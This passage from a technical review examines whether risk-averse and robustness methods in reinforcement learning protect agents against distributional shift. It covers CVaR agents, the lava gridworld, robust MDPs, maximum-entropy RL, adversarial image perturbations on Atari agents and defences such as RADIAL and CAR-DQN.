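| Achieved | 2.26 | 1.90 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −1.03 | −2.06 | −3.97 |

The agent came close to every target except a return of 4, perhaps because its training data contained too few games with such high returns. A single network could evidently use its running total in an Atari game, as a CVaR agent must. But the researchers had to shorten the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because discounting gives later points too little influence on the total. Full-length games would be a much harder test. The researchers also could not reproduce the result without rewriting the stored experience as if the agent had begun with many different stocks.

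Work from 2026 has not filled this gap. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) studies agents that combine risk sensitivity with different ways of discounting, but its Atari agent is risk-neutral. That agent trained for 10 million steps, without especially difficult games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses CVaR in tree search, a planning method that simulates possible futures before each move. Using it would not by itself make a trained policy like DQN's risk-averse. The six-game experiment from 2018 still seems to be the main evidence about risk-averse play in Atari.

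### The price of learning from the worst

Risk-averse learning also makes poor use of experience. Many methods adapt the policy gradient, the kind of update A3C uses, by playing a batch of episodes and learning only from those with the lowest returns. A method that learns from the lowest 5% uses only 20 episodes from a batch of 400.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) identified a worse problem, which it calls blindness to success. A good new strategy tends to produce high returns, so the agent discards the episodes in which it discovers the strategy.

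A maze illustrates this. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32 points. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty averaging 32 points. The expected penalty is 6.4 points, so the short route has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of trips through the zone, the penalty averages about 76 points, so the long route has the better CVaR. The standard method never learned the long route because the worst episodes, from which it learns, were those in which the agent met the guard or failed to reach the target, and never successful trips around the zone.

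Learning can even stop completely. The standard update is proportional to

sum over episodes with R ≤ q of (R − q) · ∇ log π

where R is an episode's return, q is the return at the cut-off for the worst episodes, and ∇ log π is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. If all the worst episodes have the same return, R equals q in each of them and the whole update is zero. In the maze, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and so earned identical low returns.

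Greenberg and colleagues also calculated how unlikely the agent is to escape. If a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return and β exceeds the risk level α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With α at 5%, β at 25% and 400 episodes per batch, this is below one in ten million even after a million updates.

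Many Atari games could cause the same problem. An untrained agent in Montezuma's Revenge almost always scores 0, so its worst episodes all have the same score, and the method would discard a rare success. Distributional agents don't discard whole episodes, but Greenberg and colleagues argue that similar limitations apply to them. If every action's worst 10% of returns are 0, CVaR at that level gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another, even if one sometimes leads to a reward.

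In their remedy, the agent first learns from all episodes, as a risk-neutral agent would, then gradually restricts its learning to the worst ones. Meanwhile, a separate program makes difficult conditions more common in training, for example by placing the guard in the maze more often. The learning update corrects for this, so the agent doesn't overestimate how common those conditions are.

The combined method achieved a better CVaR and a better average than the standard risk-averse method in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task. In the driving task, the risk-neutral agent had an accident, and the standard risk-averse agent stayed too far behind the car in front. The combined method kept a safe distance without falling so far back. It requires some control over the training conditions, and an Atari emulator offers little beyond the starting position, the game's built-in modes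 and the rate of sticky actions.

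## Does aversion to risk protect an agent when its world changes?

According to the 2017 claim, indifference to risk is a cause of brittleness, which suggests that a risk-averse agent would cope better when its environment changes. A mathematical argument supports this. An agent that maximises CVaR, its average return over the worst outcomes, also protects itself against certain errors in the probabilities it has learned. But the argument covers only outcomes that were possible in training, so this kind of caution helps with only some changes.

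### The lava world

Leike and colleagues tested distributional shift on a small grid called the lava world. The agent must cross a lake of lava on a bridge of safe ground. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Stepping into the lava gives a negative reward and ends the episode. On the single training map, the shortest route runs right beside the lava, according to their companion article. In the test, the bridge moves one cell up or down at random, so lava may cover that route.

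They trained Rainbow and A2C for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds each, then removed the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C's training was unstable. On the test map, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. The paper describes these as averages over all seeds, so they may include the removed runs. An agent that reaches the goal on the last possible step still earns −50, so both algorithms must have failed often. Some of the trained agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

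One would expect this erratic behaviour if training did not determine how the networks respond to lava. On the training map, the lava, walls and goal are in the same cells in every episode, so a network can learn the right move for each of the agent's positions without using its input about the lava. The agents also had small fully connected networks, which treat every cell separately and so can't easily apply what they learn about lava in one cell to lava in another.

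Leike and colleagues describe two ways to solve the problem. One is a closed-loop policy, which senses the lava and steers around it wherever it is. The other is a risk-sensitive, open-loop policy, which follows the safest path on the training map, for example by staying as far from the lava as possible. The second policy doesn't need to detect changes, and it also protects the agent from those that occur between observations.

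A simplified version of the map shows how little this caution would cost. Suppose the bridge is three rows wide, the route along its edge takes 8 steps, the route through its middle takes 10, and lava costs 50 points. On the training map, the edge route earns 42 and the middle route 40. If the bridge shifts the wrong way, an agent on the edge route enters the lava on its third step and earns −53, while the middle route still earns 40. With p as the probability of a bad shift, the middle route has the higher average return when

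42 − 95p < 40

or when p is above about 2%. Even a risk-neutral agent would therefore take the middle route if it considered a bad shift this likely.

### An adversary with a budget

CVaR has a second interpretation that explains why risk aversion might help here. Imagine an adversary who wants to lower the agent's average return by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary may multiply each probability by any factor up to a limit, as long as the new probabilities still add up to 1. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use this known property of CVaR. They write it for costs, and for returns it becomes

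CVaR_τ(Z) = min over w of the average of w · Z, with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/τ and the average of w equal to 1

Here Z is the return and w is the factor applied to each outcome. The smaller the CVaR level τ, the more the adversary can change.

The gamble from earlier sections, worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, can serve as a check. At the 50% level, the adversary may at most double a probability. The worst it can do is raise the chance of losing from 0.1 to 0.2, which lowers the chance of winning to 0.8. The average is then

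0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

which is the CVaR calculated earlier from the worst half of the outcomes. The other levels match too. At the 10% level, the adversary can make the loss certain, and at the 100% level, it can't change anything.

An agent that maximises CVaR at the 50% level also maximises its worst-case average return when the true probability of each outcome can be up to twice the agent's estimate. This makes the agent robust to some changes in its environment, although it was trained only to avoid bad outcomes.

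Chow and colleagues extended the result to a whole episode. The adversary may now change the transition probabilities at every step, but the factors along any path must satisfy

w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T ≤ 1/τ

The adversary has one budget for the whole episode, so whatever it uses on one step is unavailable later. The proof relies on the fact that a path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. The factors for each step therefore multiply into a single factor for the path, and the one-step result applies to whole paths.

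The budget explains why static CVaR was 5 and dynamic CVaR was 0 for the pair of coin tosses in the previous section. With a single budget of 2, the adversary can make one toss a certain loss but must leave the other fair. With a fresh budget at each step, it could make both tosses certain losses. Chow and colleagues consider the shared budget much less conservative, because the worst can't happen at every step.

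The equivalence is sound, but Chow and colleagues' algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It tracks the remaining budget and looks for the best action at each budget level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision step. The agent must fix its policy before the adversary divides up the budget, but the algorithm in effect lets the agent choose its actions afterwards. The algorithm can therefore overestimate the achievable CVaR and settle on a worse policy, however finely it divides the budget levels. It still gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* adds that in some problems no single budget-tracking policy is best for every starting risk level, so it recommends training a separate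 policy for each level of interest.

### What has never happened

The adversary can only multiply probabilities, so its changes affect only events that already have a nonzero probability, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* states. A CVaR agent may prepare for a rare accident to become ten times as common, but not for an accident that was impossible in training.

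On the lava world's training map, each move always has the same effect. The edge route therefore earns 42 every time, so its CVaR is 42 at every level, compared with 40 for the middle route. Even an extremely risk-averse agent would walk beside the lava, because that route has no bad outcomes on this map. A real distributional agent might learn some spread in returns from errors in its estimates, but that spread would not necessarily be greatest near the lava.

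The same applies to most of the altered Atari games. Maximising CVaR in ordinary Breakout would not prepare an agent for a red ball or a raised paddle.

### Walking beside a cliff

Randomness in training changes this conclusion, because it makes some accidents possible. In a well-known example from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent must walk from one end of a cliff to the other. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. To explore, it takes one action in ten at random.

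The example compares Q-learning, the rule behind DQN, with a rule called Sarsa. Sarsa replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning learns to walk along the edge of the cliff, which is the shortest path. A random action there leads off the cliff about one time in four, so each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of a fall. This risk lowers the return by at least 2.5 points per step on average. Q-learning's target leaves out this loss because it is calculated as if the next action will be the best one. Sarsa's target includes the random actions, so Sarsa learns a longer path away from the cliff and earns more during training.

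Sarsa is still risk-neutral. It maximises the average return of an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, and walking along the cliff edge lowers that average. Sutton and Barto note that if exploration gradually falls to zero, Sarsa and Q-learning both learn to walk along the edge.

Leike and colleagues saw a similar contrast in another of their gridworlds, where the agent could drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points but would then choose 90% of its actions at random. Rainbow drank the whisky when trained with its usual Q-learning target and avoided it when trained with Sarsa's.

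Like Sarsa, A2C learns from the actions it takes, so its randomness could in principle have kept it away from the lava. But in the lava world, Leike and colleagues reduced its entropy bonus to 0 or 0.01 halfway through training, which removes most of the pressure to keep acting randomly.

Randomness in the environment is a more dependable source of caution, because it doesn't fade and both learning rules account for it. Suppose that 1% of moves in the simplified lava world go in a random direction. An agent that walks past three cells of lava then has a 0.75% chance of falling in. The table leaves out the few points that the agent would lose to other slips.

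| Situation | Edge route | Middle route |
|---|---|---|
| No noise: average and CVaR at any level | 42 | 40 |
| 1% noise: average | 41.3 | 40 |
| 1% noise: CVaR at the 10% level | 34.9 | 40 |
| Bridge shifted the wrong way, no noise | −53 | 40 |

With noise, the risk-neutral agent still chooses the edge, while the CVaR agent moves to the middle because the adversary can multiply the chance of a fall by ten. The middle also happens to be safe when the bridge shifts, so this precaution against noise protects the CVaR agent from the shift too, even though the agent has no information that the bridge can shift.

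### Tests on moved obstacles and noisy robots

Chow and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which a simulated vehicle had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and 5% of its moves went to a random neighbouring cell. They computed one risk-neutral policy and one for CVaR at the 11% level on the original map. They then made 20 new maps by giving each obstacle a 50% chance of moving one cell, and ran each policy 20 times on each map.

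The risk-neutral policy hit an obstacle in over 120 of the 400 runs, and the risk-averse policy in 5. On successful runs, the average cost was 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.9 for the risk-averse one. Each move costs 1 and the start and destination are 48 rows apart, so these costs must be discounted. The gap between them corresponds to roughly ten extra steps for the risk-averse policy.

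This is the best evidence here that risk aversion can protect an agent from a change it has never met, but the case was a favourable one. The noise moved the vehicle by one cell and the test moved the obstacles by one cell, so keeping a distance from obstacles helped with both. The policies also came from a planning algorithm that knew the map and the noise exactly, whereas an agent that learns from experience would first have to hit enough obstacles to estimate the danger. Because of the flaw that Hau and colleagues found, the risk-averse policy may not have had the best possible CVaR, but the flaw doesn't change how often the two policies crashed.

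Risk aversion has also shown some benefit in agents with neural networks. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) trained simulated robots to walk or run, using an actor-critic method that learns a distribution of returns. The risk-averse versions maximised CVaR instead of the mean. The researchers tested the trained policies by adding random noise of several strengths to the forces the policies applied.

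On BipedalWalker, every risk-averse policy did better than the risk-neutral one at every noise level. On HalfCheetah, the best policy was only very mildly cautious, ignoring the top 10% of returns, whereas on Walker2d the best one averaged only the worst half. Anyone using the method would therefore have to find the right level of caution for each robot, perhaps without being able to test the disturbance in advance.

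The best policies on HalfCheetah and Walker2d also did best without added noise, so part of their advantage may come from walking better in general, as with the risk-averse Atari agents that scored higher in Asterix and Assault. The agents had also explored with random noise in their actions during training, so the disturbance was not entirely new to them. Singh and colleagues did not change the terrain or the robots' bodies, so their results are little evidence of how caution would help with a shifted bridge.

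For Atari, sticky actions are the closest equivalent to noisy movement. They would give a risk-averse agent in Breakout a reason to get its paddle into position early, in case a move is delayed. This might help if the ball sped up, but not if it turned red.

### Aversion to the unfamiliar

An agent that optimizes CVaR is averse to chance, because it gives extra weight to the bad results of an action it has seen turn out both well and badly. When the map changes, the agent needs to be averse to the unfamiliar, which depends on how little it knows. An agent can face one kind of uncertainty with little of the other. If it has tossed a coin a million times, it knows the odds well but still can't predict the next toss. A corridor it has never entered may be safe, but the agent still has reason to be cautious there. Ghosh and colleagues call this second kind of uncertainty epistemic. Leike and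 colleagues list better uncertainty estimates for neural networks among the possible remedies for distributional shift.

One common way to estimate this uncertainty is to measure disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting parameters. On familiar screens, training pushes the networks towards the same answers. On unfamiliar ones, they may disagree because parameters that training never adjusted keep their random values. Averaging their answers also cancels some of this randomness. If nine networks have independent errors of the same typical size, the error of their average is a third as large. But networks trained on the same games can learn the same shortcut, such as following the opponent's paddle in Pong. When that shortcut fails, they will agree on the wrong move, and the estimated uncertainty will be low.

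Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tried ensembles of DQN agents on 5-by-5 grids with one lava cell and one goal. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for entering the lava, and got nothing if it ran out of time. They trained the agents on up to 1,000 grids and tested them on new ones. In a harder version, the agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around it and uncovered the map as it moved. Ordinary DQN still entered the lava on new grids even after training on 1,000.

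They tested two main changes to DQN. The first averaged the action values of nine separately trained networks. The second added a danger classifier, a network trained on the agent's own experience to predict whether an action would lead straight into lava. If the predicted danger was too high, the agent considered its next-best action, and the episode ended if no action was acceptable. The classifier resembles the one that Saunders and colleagues trained on human decisions, but it needs no human supervisor because the agent can fall into simulated lava during training.

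Both changes reduced the number of falls significantly, even with very few training grids. In one new grid, one of the nine networks would have walked into the lava, but the average of all nine avoided it. The classifier could be too cautious. With more than 100 training grids, the agent that used only the classifier fell less often than ordinary DQN but also reached the goal less often. None of the agents was perfect on new grids.

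These improvements don't show that aversion to the unfamiliar works. Averaging makes the agent's choices less erratic, but disagreement between the networks doesn't make the agent avoid an action. A more cautious rule would subtract a penalty for disagreement from each action's value. The classifier is closer to the closed-loop solution, since it recognises lava in new places. Strictly speaking, the new grids also involved no distributional shift, because they came from the same generator as the training grids.

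Kenton and colleagues made more direct use of disagreement in a simplified version of CoinRun, where lava was the only obstacle. They trained five PPO agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents' decisions didn't significantly reduce the number of falls. The researchers then examined whether the agents' value estimates could give warning of a fall, using the quantity

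U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are adjustable weights. An agent could call for human help when U passed some threshold. On 1,000 new levels, including σ made the warnings more accurate for agents trained on 10 levels, so the disagreement did contain information about danger. It helped less for agents trained on more levels, and less for predicting a fall ten steps ahead than one step ahead.

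The timing limits how useful such warnings would be. On the small grids, the agent entered the lava as soon as it chose the wrong move, so blocking that move was enough. In CoinRun, the mistake is often a jump that ends in the lava several steps later, and the agent can't change course enough in mid-air to avoid it. A warning one step before the fall would usually come too late for a human to help.

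## How well do the robustness methods work?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) included robustness to distributional shift in its list of practical research problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) cites it as one of several attempts to turn general worries about AI into technical problems. The gridworlds were meant as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such simple environments is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder. The failures of Rainbow and A2C were therefore a reason to develop better methods. For distributional shift, the 2017 paper suggested robust control, entropy-regularised control and better uncertainty estimates for neural networks.

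### Planning for the worst model

Robust control means designing a controller for a range of possible systems instead of a single one. Its counterpart in reinforcement learning is the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single set of transition probabilities P with a whole set U of candidates. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, state the aim as finding the policy π that achieves

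max over π of [ min over P in U of the expected return of π under P ]

Suppose U contains two versions of Breakout, one with the normal ball and one with a fast ball, and the agent can choose between two policies. The scores are invented.

| Policy | Normal ball | Fast ball | Worst case | Average, half of games with each ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for the edges of the wall | 400 | 20 | 20 | 210 |
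| Keep the paddle near the centre | 300 | 150 | 150 | 225 |

An agent trained only on the normal game would aim for the edges. The max-min rule picks the central policy because its worst result is better (150 against 20), and would do so even if only one game in a million had a fast ball. Domain randomisation, which trains the agent on randomly varied versions of the task, maximises the average result instead. It also picks the central policy when half the games have a fast ball, but would pick the edges if fewer than about 43% did.

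The choice of U matters as much as the max-min rule. If U included a third version in which every policy scores 0, both policies would have a worst case of 0 and the rule couldn't choose between them. If U is too small, it leaves out the change that actually happens.

Researchers usually build U by taking the transition probabilities of the training environment and adding everything within a fixed distance of them, separately for each state and action. The agent can then work out values one step at a time:

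Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + min over P in U(s, a) of the average of V(s′)

However, the imagined adversary gets a new budget at every step, as it does with dynamic CVaR, so the agent may be very pessimistic over a long game.

Ghosh and colleagues give an algorithm that learns such a policy only by interacting with the training environment. They measure its regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best robust policy during learning. The regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and its bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, which is important for games with enormous numbers of possible screens. The bound does depend on the complexity of the agent's value functions, so it doesn't guarantee low regret for an arbitrary neural network.

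The theory also assumes that no model in U allows a transition that was impossible in training. Without this assumption, the agent could need exponentially many samples, because it would have to prepare for events it never sees. But if the original game is deterministic, as Atari games are without sticky actions, the assumption leaves that game as the only model in U, and the max-min rule then offers no protection.

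### Training against an opponent

A more practical approach is to have a second agent look for the worst case. Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained an agent and an opponent together in a zero-sum game, where the opponent tried to disturb the agent. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), this can improve both the agent's ordinary performance and its robustness to changes in conditions such as mass or friction.

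In adversarial training, the opponent can produce only the disturbances its designers allow. An opponent that pushes a robot's limbs may prepare the robot for a heavier load, but not for a new camera angle. The opponent must also learn well enough to find the agent's weaknesses, which makes training more complicated.

Methods designed specifically for robustness may not always be necessary. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) compared two such methods with an agent that received a large bonus for acting randomly, using simulated robots whose masses differed from those in training. With five training runs per method, the agent with the bonus did at least about as well as the other two.

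### What randomness protects against

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the expected sum of

r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(π(sₜ))

where H is the entropy of its choice of action and α is the weight of the bonus. Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for a suitable set of altered reward functions, this is equivalent to maximising the return under the worst of them.

They use an example with two actions, worth 2 and 1. Suppose an adversary can lower these rewards by d₁ and d₂, where a negative number raises the reward, as long as

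exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) ≤ 2

The unaltered rewards just satisfy the limit. If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary can lower its reward by almost 0.69, to about 1.31, by making the unused action more valuable. With α at 1, the maximum-entropy agent takes the better action 73% of the time. The adversary's best response is then to make both actions worth 1.62, so the agent's worst case is better than 1.31. In the unaltered task, however, it earns 1.73 on average instead of 2.

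The result for altered dynamics has more conditions. To protect a reward r against changes in what follows from an action, the designer has to train the agent on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) · log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a)

T is the number of steps in the episode, and the last term measures how random the environment's response is. The logarithm makes low rewards count heavily, much as in risk-averse methods. For this reward, the maximum-entropy objective gives a lower bound on the worst-case result over a set of altered dynamics. When the actions are discrete, the size of that set is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy is protected against larger changes. The set allows large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

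Breakout doesn't meet these conditions. The proof takes the logarithm of the reward, so every reward must be positive, but most steps in Breakout earn 0. The measure of change also becomes infinite if the new game rules out a transition that was certain in training, as happens in a deterministic game when the ball always moves at twice the speed. The theorems concern changes to rewards and dynamics, so they don't cover a new background either.

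A3C's entropy bonus is too small to provide much of this protection. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a relatively large α, while A3C used 0.01 for the Atari games. With a weight that small, the agent acts noticeably randomly only when choosing between actions whose values differ by a few hundredths. A3C also adds the bonus only to the update for the current state and leaves future entropy out of its returns, so it doesn't learn to prefer positions from which many different actions would work.

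In one simulated task, a robot had to push a puck to a goal. Standard training produced a policy that always used the same route, and it almost always hit an obstacle that the researchers added for the test. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which still worked. When the researchers moved the puck mid-episode, only the policy with the largest weight on the entropy bonus coped with the larger displacements.

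In another task, the robot had to insert a peg in a hole, and a search program chose the worst place to move the hole to. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only a little. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and neither worked at larger distances.

Adding the same amount of noise to every action is not a good substitute for maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, this noise helped a standard policy get around a new obstacle but also sent it into heavily penalized areas. The maximum-entropy policy varied its actions very little near those areas and more where it had room. These results favor maximum-entropy training, but the standard agent learned with TD3 and the maximum-entropy agent with SAC, so entropy may not explain the whole difference.

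### Detecting unfamiliar input

An agent that can't handle a new situation might at least recognise it. The usual design computes a score for each observation, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the agent acts as usual. Otherwise it stops or hands control to a person or a simpler program. The designer sets the threshold so that few training observations score above it. A lower threshold catches more real changes but causes more false alarms.

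False alarms add up quickly in a video game because DQN makes 4,500 decisions in five minutes of play. If each decision had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, there would be 4.5 per game on average, and only about 1% of games would have none. The rate would have to be about 1 in 43,000 for nine games in ten to have none. In practice, false alarms would cluster because successive screens are similar, so fewer games would be affected. Waiting for several alarms in a row would also help, but it delays the response.

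The agent also needs a safe action to take after an alarm. Stopping may be reasonable for a delivery robot, but in Breakout it means losing the ball. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method in which a master agent detects an adversary and switches between several policies. This can help only if one of the policies works under the disturbance.

Some changes don't show up in an agent's first observations. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right otherwise. Suppose the probabilities are swapped and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes, so a detector that uses only first observations can't detect the change. It becomes visible only when the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

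In such cases, their evaluation framework falls back on comparing average performance before and after a suspected change. This requires measuring performance during use, and it flags a change only after the agent has started doing badly. They also point out that a drop in performance doesn't prove that the environment has changed.

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) proposes detecting deliberately altered pictures instead of training the agent to resist them, partly because of doubts about how robust such training makes an agent.

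### Tiny changes to the picture

In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues found that changes to the input images too small for a person to notice could sharply reduce the scores of trained Atari agents, including those of DQN and A3C. An attacker uses the network to compute changes that push it towards a different action. Random noise of the same size is usually much less harmful, so these attacks test the worst case rather than the conditions an agent would normally meet.

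Zhang and colleagues model attacks on an agent's observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state s, an adversary shows the agent a different state v(s) from a permitted set B(s), which usually contains images close to the original. The agent chooses its action based on v(s), but the game continues from s. In a robust Markov decision process, by contrast, the agent sees the true state and the adversary changes what happens next.

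Because of this difference, a random policy can beat every policy that makes a fixed choice in each state, and sometimes no policy that acts on the current observation alone is best in all states. Neither can happen in an ordinary Markov decision process. In one example with three states, an adversary that makes each state look like another can leave the policy that is optimal without an adversary with zero return, while a policy that acts completely at random is unaffected and still gets some reward.

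There is also a limit on how much the adversary can cost the agent:

largest loss in value ≤ K · (largest change in the policy's action probabilities)

K = 2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · (largest possible reward)

The change in action probabilities ranges from 0, when the policy acts the same on both pictures, to 1, when the two sets of likely actions don't overlap. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, K is 19,802. No state can be worth more than 100, so the limit, K times the change, is informative only if the change stays below about 0.005. The limit is more useful as a reason for the defence than as a prediction of scores, because it shows that an agent loses nothing if its choices don't change.

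For DQN, the defence adds a penalty to the usual loss. Let a* be the action the network prefers for the original picture. The penalty is

max( largest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*), −c )

where the largest value is over all permitted pictures ŝ and all actions a other than a*. Suppose the network prefers "left" in some Breakout position, but on one permitted picture it values "left" at 1.8 and "right" at 2.1. If that is the worst case, the penalty is 0.3, and training lowers it by raising "left" relative to "right". Once "left" leads by at least c on every permitted picture, the penalty can't fall any further.

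This works better than training on altered pictures. Zhang and colleagues report that putting such pictures in the replay memory made training unstable or helped little against strong attacks. In an earlier attempt on Pong, adversarial training raised DQN's score under attack only from −21, the lowest possible, to −5.

Later defences change the added term. RADIAL calculates upper and lower bounds on each action's value over the permitted pictures and penalises overlap between different actions' ranges. WocaR-RL estimates the policy's worst-case value and trains the agent to raise it along with ordinary performance. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) distinguish these methods from attack-driven ones, which train the agent on deliberately disturbed episodes.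 Some attack-driven methods also use reinforcement learning to train the adversary that creates the disturbances.

The defences have improved. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) compares several of them with a newer method, CAR-DQN, on Road Runner. The table gives the highest and lowest average scores across the paper's test conditions. Each average is over 50 episodes.

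| Agent | Highest average | Lowest average | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-adversarial DQN | 46,372 | 3,074 | 7% |
| WocaR-DQN | 45,636 | 6,538 | 14% |
| CAR-DQN | 49,456 | 15,592 | 32% |

Even the best of the three lost about two thirds of its score in its worst condition. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) confirms that agents with the earlier defences are much harder to attack than plain ones. It also notes that state-adversarial DQN and RADIAL used a simpler version of the Atari setting, in which the agent sees one frame instead of four. So their scores are not directly comparable with those of the original DQN.

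### Does one kind of robustness bring another?

Nobody would expect a defence against tiny computed changes to help with a faster ball, but it might help with other changes to the picture, because it teaches the network to ignore small differences between pictures. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether it does, using changes that need no knowledge of the network, such as a slight blur, a rotation of a few degrees, or a shift of one or two pixels.

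These changes often harmed undefended agents as much as computed attacks did. In James Bond, a change in brightness and contrast lowered the agent's score by 91% on the scale used below, compared with 45% for the computed attack. The comparison is a little unfair because the attack was designed to find the smallest change that would alter the agent's choice, rather than the most damaging change.

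Korkmaz then compared plain Double DQN with agents trained using the state-adversarial defence and RADIAL. The measure was

impact = (normal score − altered score) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

so 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Change | Bank Heist: state-adversarial | Bank Heist: RADIAL | Bank Heist: plain | Pong: state-adversarial | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: plain |
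|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Change of perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

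The table shows that the defences gave very little protection against most of these changes. Nearly every agent collapsed, whatever its training. The figures don't show that the defences made agents weaker, because most of the differences are tiny and the one large difference favours a defence. The state-adversarial agent in Bank Heist was almost unaffected by blur.

The evidence for Korkmaz's stronger claim, that plain agents are more robust, comes from a second test that varied the strength of each change. Brightening every pixel by 3.1 to 20 units made the adversarially trained agent fail almost completely but hardly affected the plain agent. This is a much better comparison, because the plain agent could still play at these strengths. Korkmaz found the same pattern over a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression artefacts.

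The proposed explanation is that computed attacks mainly add fine detail to a picture, whereas a change in brightness or perspective affects its coarse structure, so training against one could make the network more sensitive to the other. The frequency analysis confirms this difference but doesn't test whether it causes the collapse. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* repeats the criticism of adversarial training, but it relies on Korkmaz's own studies, so it isn't independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues report that their defences improved performance in several environments even without an adversary. This doesn't answer the criticism, because an agent can play the normal game better and still fail when the screen gets brighter.

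*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) argues that defences such as the state-adversarial method, RADIAL and WocaR would also struggle with changes to the environment's initial state, because they were designed for a different threat.

The same problem appears outside this family of defences. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark that tests agents on visual changes they have not trained on. The table gives success rates in percent for a simulated robot hand under the harder version of each change. The training figures are approximate because the researchers read them off published graphs.

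| Method | Training conditions | New colours | Moving background and lights | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 | 22 |

The three methods performed about equally well in training. PIE-G did best with new colours and moving backgrounds but lost most of its success with a new camera view, where SGQN did best. In a driving simulator, SVEA scored 98 in mildly different weather, slightly above its training score of about 90, but only 3.3 on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues classify both the weather and the road layout as changes to the initial state, so success with one change doesn't guarantee success with another of the same type.

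Continued learning doesn't remove these differences. The same researchers trained DQN, A2C and PPO on a 30-by-30 grid, changed one part of the task after 250 episodes, and continued training for another 150. When the obstacles began to move, DQN returned close to its earlier success rate, but PPO recovered very little. When the agent's view shifted by one cell in each direction, performance dropped sharply for DQN and A2C but only slightly for PPO. Each condition had only five runs, so the exact ranking may not be reliable, but no algorithm adapted best to every change.

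## Do the findings hold for later agents and language models?

Most of the agents discussed so far learned one game, or one family of levels, from random starting parameters. Later agents play Atari far better, and developers now also use reinforcement learning to adapt language models and robot policies pretrained on large collections of text and images. Evidence that these systems are less brittle has to come from tests that change the task, because a system can score higher on an unchanged task without being less brittle.

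### Stronger Atari agents

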